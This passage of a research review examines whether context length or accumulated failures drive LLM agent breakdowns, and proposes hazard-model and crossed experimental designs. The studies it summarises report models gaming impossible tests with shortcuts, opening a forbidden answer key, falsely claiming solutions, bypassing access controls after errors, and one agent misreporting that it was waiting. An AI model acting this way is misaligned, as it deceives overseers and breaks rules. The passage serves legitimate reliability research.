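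This increase is hard to attribute to accumulated failures, because a model answering questions about documents has no long record of failed actions to copy. The increase supports a link between long contexts and endless output, at least in some models, at lengths that none of the three timing studies tested. The software and hardware that run a model can also cause endless output. Llama 4 models almost never hit the output limit in the main tests, but on one type of chip they produced an endless stream of replacement characters, the symbols a computer displays when it can't read text.

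## Context length against failure count

Premise 5 is that context length explains the timing of breakdowns at least as well as the number of steps an agent has taken or the number of failures it has met. To separate the effect of failures from the effect of length, researchers have to vary the number of failures in a history while keeping its length the same.

### Planting mistakes in a history of fixed length

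*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. If the total is 40 and the next word stands for −15, the right answer is 25.

The main measure was turn accuracy, which counts a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. An early mistake therefore doesn't make every later turn count as wrong, unlike in Mittal's step-count study. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Turn accuracy also fell over successive turns, so the risk of a mistake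 on each turn was rising.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. All versions of the history had the same format and number of turns, so they were nearly the same length.

Even with no mistakes in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1. Sinha and colleagues attribute this loss to context length, although the number of earlier turns could also be partly responsible. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, and length can't explain that further loss. They call this effect self-conditioning, in which a model trained to predict likely text tends to follow a series of mistakes with another mistake.

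With an error-free history, larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100. Length alone therefore did them almost no harm, at least over a hundred exchanges of one word and one number, which probably come to a few thousand tokens. Mistakes in the history still made these models less accurate.

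Past mistakes did not reduce the accuracy of Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering. At turn 100, these models were about as accurate when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Prompting other models to work step by step did not have the same benefit.

Reasoning may not protect models on other tasks. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that wrong solutions in the context make reasoning models more prone to structurally similar errors, even when the prompt marks the solutions as wrong. A failed solution gives the model more to imitate than a running total does, because it contains an approach that the model might follow again.

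Limiting the context to the most recent turns also helped Gemma 3 12B, but this shortens the context and removes mistakes at the same time. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects in conversations where a user reveals a task bit by bit. It replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", either once or repeated to match the original reply's length. In the 264 conversations where both versions were compared, the short replacement raised the average score by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the long one by 0.068. The harm came from the content of the replies, and their length made almost no difference. However, replies were capped at 1,000 tokens, so these contexts were short too.

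None of these experiments measured loops or other breakdowns. The running-total task measured wrong answers, and the models received no feedback that their answers were wrong, so the planted mistakes were not failures they had encountered. To connect the effect with agents, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. In one such failure, a shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The researchers acknowledge that these judgments are subjective. The percentages also don't separate the effect of mistakes from that of context length, because the agents' histories grew as their mistakes accumulated.

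### Breakdowns after a few rejections

Soligo and colleagues studied distress, which is closer to a breakdown. They tested nine models from seven families and had another model score each reply from 0 (no negative emotion) to 10 (extreme distress). In the longest test, the model attempted an impossible number puzzle and received seven flat rejections, such as "Still incorrect." Gemma 27B's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Most of its conversations reached at least 5, compared with less than 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families, including versions of Claude, GPT, Grok, Qwen and OLMo.

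Soligo and colleagues ran two control experiments to test what drove the distress. In one, they replaced the rejections with neutral messages such as "Continue" and "Okay". The puzzle was still impossible and the context still grew with every turn, but the average score stayed at about 1.7. In the other, they kept the rejections and hid the model's earlier replies from it. The score then rose from 1.7 to only 3.4, and about 14% of replies reached 5 by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% when the model could see its replies. Hiding the replies also shortened the context, but length is an unlikely explanation because the score stayed flat as the neutral conversations grew. Seeing its own distressed replies seems to have made the model more distressed.

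Training determined how the models reacted. Before the training that turns a model into an assistant, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed similar amounts of distress. That training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. Further training on 280 pairs of calm and distressed replies cut Gemma's rate of high-distress replies from 35% to 0.3%. But when the researchers put the beginning of an extremely distressed reply in the retrained model's context, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more for distress.

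Rejection can change what a model does as well as what it writes. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, gave Gemma 3 27B up to seven rejections, or the same number of neutral replies, and then an opportunity to misbehave by claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle, opening a forbidden answer key, agreeing with a false statement or quitting. It misbehaved in 65% of cases after seven rejections and 49% after seven neutral replies. Nearly all the difference came from opening the answer key, which is rule-breaking rather than incoherence.

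The model's judged frustration rose with each rejection but fell almost to zero after a single neutral message at the end, even though all the rejections were still in the context. The total number of failures may therefore matter less than how recent they are. However, the model's scores on a questionnaire about negative feelings stayed elevated, so the effect had not fully disappeared.

### Desperation inside the model

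In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for signs of such reactions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories. From these recordings they calculated a vector for each emotion, a pattern of activity that represents the concept. Researchers can use these vectors to detect when the model is representing desperation, but not to determine whether it feels anything.

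In one coding task, the model had to write a function that sums a list, but one test required an impossible speed. Activity along the "desperate" vector rose when the first attempt failed and kept rising with later failures. The model then noticed that every test used evenly spaced numbers and wrote a shortcut that worked only for those. The activity dropped when the tests passed, partly returned while the model checked its solution, and then dropped again. The context was still growing, so its length can't explain the drop.

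This is a single transcript, but Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the vector affects behavior by suppressing or strengthening it across seven tasks with impossible tests. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% at the strongest suppression to about 70% at the strongest boost. In Gemma, Jhaveri and colleagues found that boosting desperation slightly lowered misbehavior, by the same amount as boosting a random pattern. The technique may have failed there because they used weak boosts.

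The "desperate" vector also responded to a shrinking token budget. During a long coding session, it became active as the model wrote "We're at 501k tokens, so I need to be efficient". Sofroniew and colleagues chose this excerpt from transcripts with especially strong activity, and they don't report how often this happens. The 501k figure may also count all the tokens used in the session, not the length of the current context. Still, the excerpt suggests that length could cause trouble without any loss of attention, because a high token count could affect the model the way bad news does. That would resemble context anxiety, and hiding the count might prevent it.

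A single ordinary error can also set off drastic behavior. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) simulated errors such as missing files and broken links, and agents responded with unsafe acts in 64.9% of 2,000 runs. "Meltdown" in the title refers to acts such as bypassing access controls, which usually require a coherent agent.

### Sufficient does not mean solely responsible

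The rejection experiments show that failures can cause some models to break down even without a long context. Eight turns about a number puzzle probably take up several thousand tokens, a small part of Gemma's context window. The breakdowns began with a setback, as in Vending-Bench, where the setback was misread delivery dates.

They don't show that length is harmless, because none of the conversations was long. There is also some direct evidence of harm. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) started with a prompt containing a correct worked example and lengthened it by repeating the example. Accuracy eventually fell below the baselines, although nothing in the added text was wrong. (Repetition is an odd kind of filler, so ordinary text of the same length might do less damage.)

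Failures alone also don't cause breakdowns in every model. The same seven rejections had almost no effect on Claude, GPT and the other comparison models. A long context might make one of these models more sensitive to failure, and tests with only short conversations would not show it.

### Why ordinary logs can't settle the question

Developers have records of enormous numbers of agent runs, and it is tempting to look for the answer there. Consider again the hypothetical coding agent whose context grows by 2,000 tokens at each step, and suppose that exactly every fifth step fails. Leaving out the starting prompt, after each failure

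failures = tokens / 10,000.

Let L be the context length in units of 10,000 tokens and F the number of failures, and suppose that the log-odds of a breakdown are a + bL + cF. Since L and F are always equal, this becomes a + (b + c)L, so a regression can estimate the sum b + c but not b and c separately. If the sum is 0.3, the data are equally consistent with b = 0.3 and c = 0, where only length matters; with b = 0 and c = 0.3, where only failures matter; and with b = −0.1 and c = 0.4, where a longer context lowers the odds of a breakdown for a given number of failures.

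Real logs are less regular, so a regression will estimate the effects of context length and failure count separately, but the estimates may be very imprecise. If length and failures have a correlation of 0.95, researchers need about ten times as many runs to reach the precision they would have if the two were uncorrelated.

More data also won't remove the influence of task difficulty, which can affect length, failures and the risk of a breakdown all at once.

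The timing in a log can also mislead readers about when a failure began. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to trace where the fault began in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The typical fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible symptom was 67% of the run.

In one example, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The cause dates from the first 17 or so of its 98 actions, although a log would show an agent stuck in a long context. A count of failed actions might also miss the cause, because the message went through.

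### A hazard model

If researchers can make length and failures vary independently, a hazard model can estimate the effect of each. Let h be the hazard of a breakdown at the next step. Let L be the context length before that step, F the number of failures so far and S the number of steps taken. Then

ln(h / (1 − h)) = a + bL + cF + dS + e(L × F).

Researchers list every step of every run, leaving out those after a breakdown, and mark whether a breakdown began at each step. They then fit a logistic regression to the list, with further terms for the task and the AI model.

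The coefficient b measures the effect of length on an agent with no failures, and c measures the effect of each failure when L is zero. It therefore makes sense to measure L from a typical short context, such as 20,000 tokens, rather than from an empty one. The last coefficient, e, shows whether failures do more damage in longer contexts. If e is zero, each additional failure multiplies the odds of a breakdown by the same factor at every length.

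A small constant risk at every step is part of a. The coefficient d is positive only if the risk grows with the number of steps, after accounting for length and failures. Jhaveri and colleagues' neutral message is also a reason to try a version of F that counts only recent failures.

Researchers have already applied models of this kind to language models. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) estimates when agents make a claim that ends their episode, using a separate baseline for each step instead of dS. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) estimates when a model becomes inconsistent, and its predictors include prompt length, subject, difficulty and the drift in meaning between turns. Neither paper's model has a term for past failures.

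### Crossing length with failures

The most direct way to separate the effects of context length and failure count is to vary both in the same experiment. Suppose researchers prepare four versions of a coding agent's history, each with 40 steps and the same work still to do. Tool results average 500 tokens per step in two versions and 5,000 in the other two, which gives contexts of 20,000 and 200,000 tokens. At each length, one version has 2 failed steps and the other has 16. The researchers then let the agent continue from each version for 20 steps and record whether a breakdown begins.

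These hypothetical results, in percent of runs that break down, show what each explanation predicts:

| Context and failures | Only length matters | Only failures matter | Each adds to the risk | Harmful only together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tokens, 2 failures | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 200,000 tokens, 2 failures | 27 | 4 | 11 | 4 |
| 20,000 tokens, 16 failures | 4 | 27 | 11 | 4 |
| 200,000 tokens, 16 failures | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |

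The top and bottom rows are the same under every explanation, and ordinary logs consist mostly of these two cases. The two middle rows distinguish the explanations, but those cases seldom occur unless someone creates them. If only the number of steps mattered, all four rows would be equal.

In the column where each adds to the risk, length and failures each triple the odds of a breakdown. Together they multiply the odds by nine, which raises the rate from 4% to 27%. This corresponds to e = 0 in the hazard model, meaning no interaction. Adding the two increases of 7 percentage points would give only 18%, so a researcher who works in percentage points would find an interaction.

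The experiment would need about 220 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 4% and 11% at the 5% significance level.

Researchers also can't produce the low-failure versions just by deleting failures from the record, as Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They saved 319 states in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a grid, such as a weekly plan, and gave each state to another model to continue. In one comparison, they rewrote the record to show the agent entering the correct value, while the grid still held the wrong one. The share of the next few entries that the new model got right fell from 50% to 44%. A truthful note about the mistake raised it to 66%, compared with 51% for a neutral note.

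Both comparisons used histories with the same token count, so length played no part. They show that hiding a past mistake from the history can do more harm than leaving it there. The planted failures in the crossed experiment should therefore be actions that change nothing, such as searching for a file that doesn't exist, so that all four versions start from the same state. The failures should also differ from one another, since Gumaan found that small models copy failed calls from their own history.

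No study appears to have run all four conditions with contexts as long as those of real agents. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) uses artificial padding to separate context length from the number of items a model has to process, but those items are not failures. Sinha and colleagues varied the share of mistakes and the number of turns independently, though only on arithmetic in short contexts. The largest models they tested without reasoning fit the prediction that only failures matter, while the smaller ones lost accuracy from both mistakes and additional turns.

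The rejection experiment by Jhaveri and colleagues covers two of the four conditions, since it compares seven rejections with seven neutral replies in a short context. Repeating both after 100,000 tokens of ordinary text would cover the other two, and would fit in Gemma 3's 128,000-token window.
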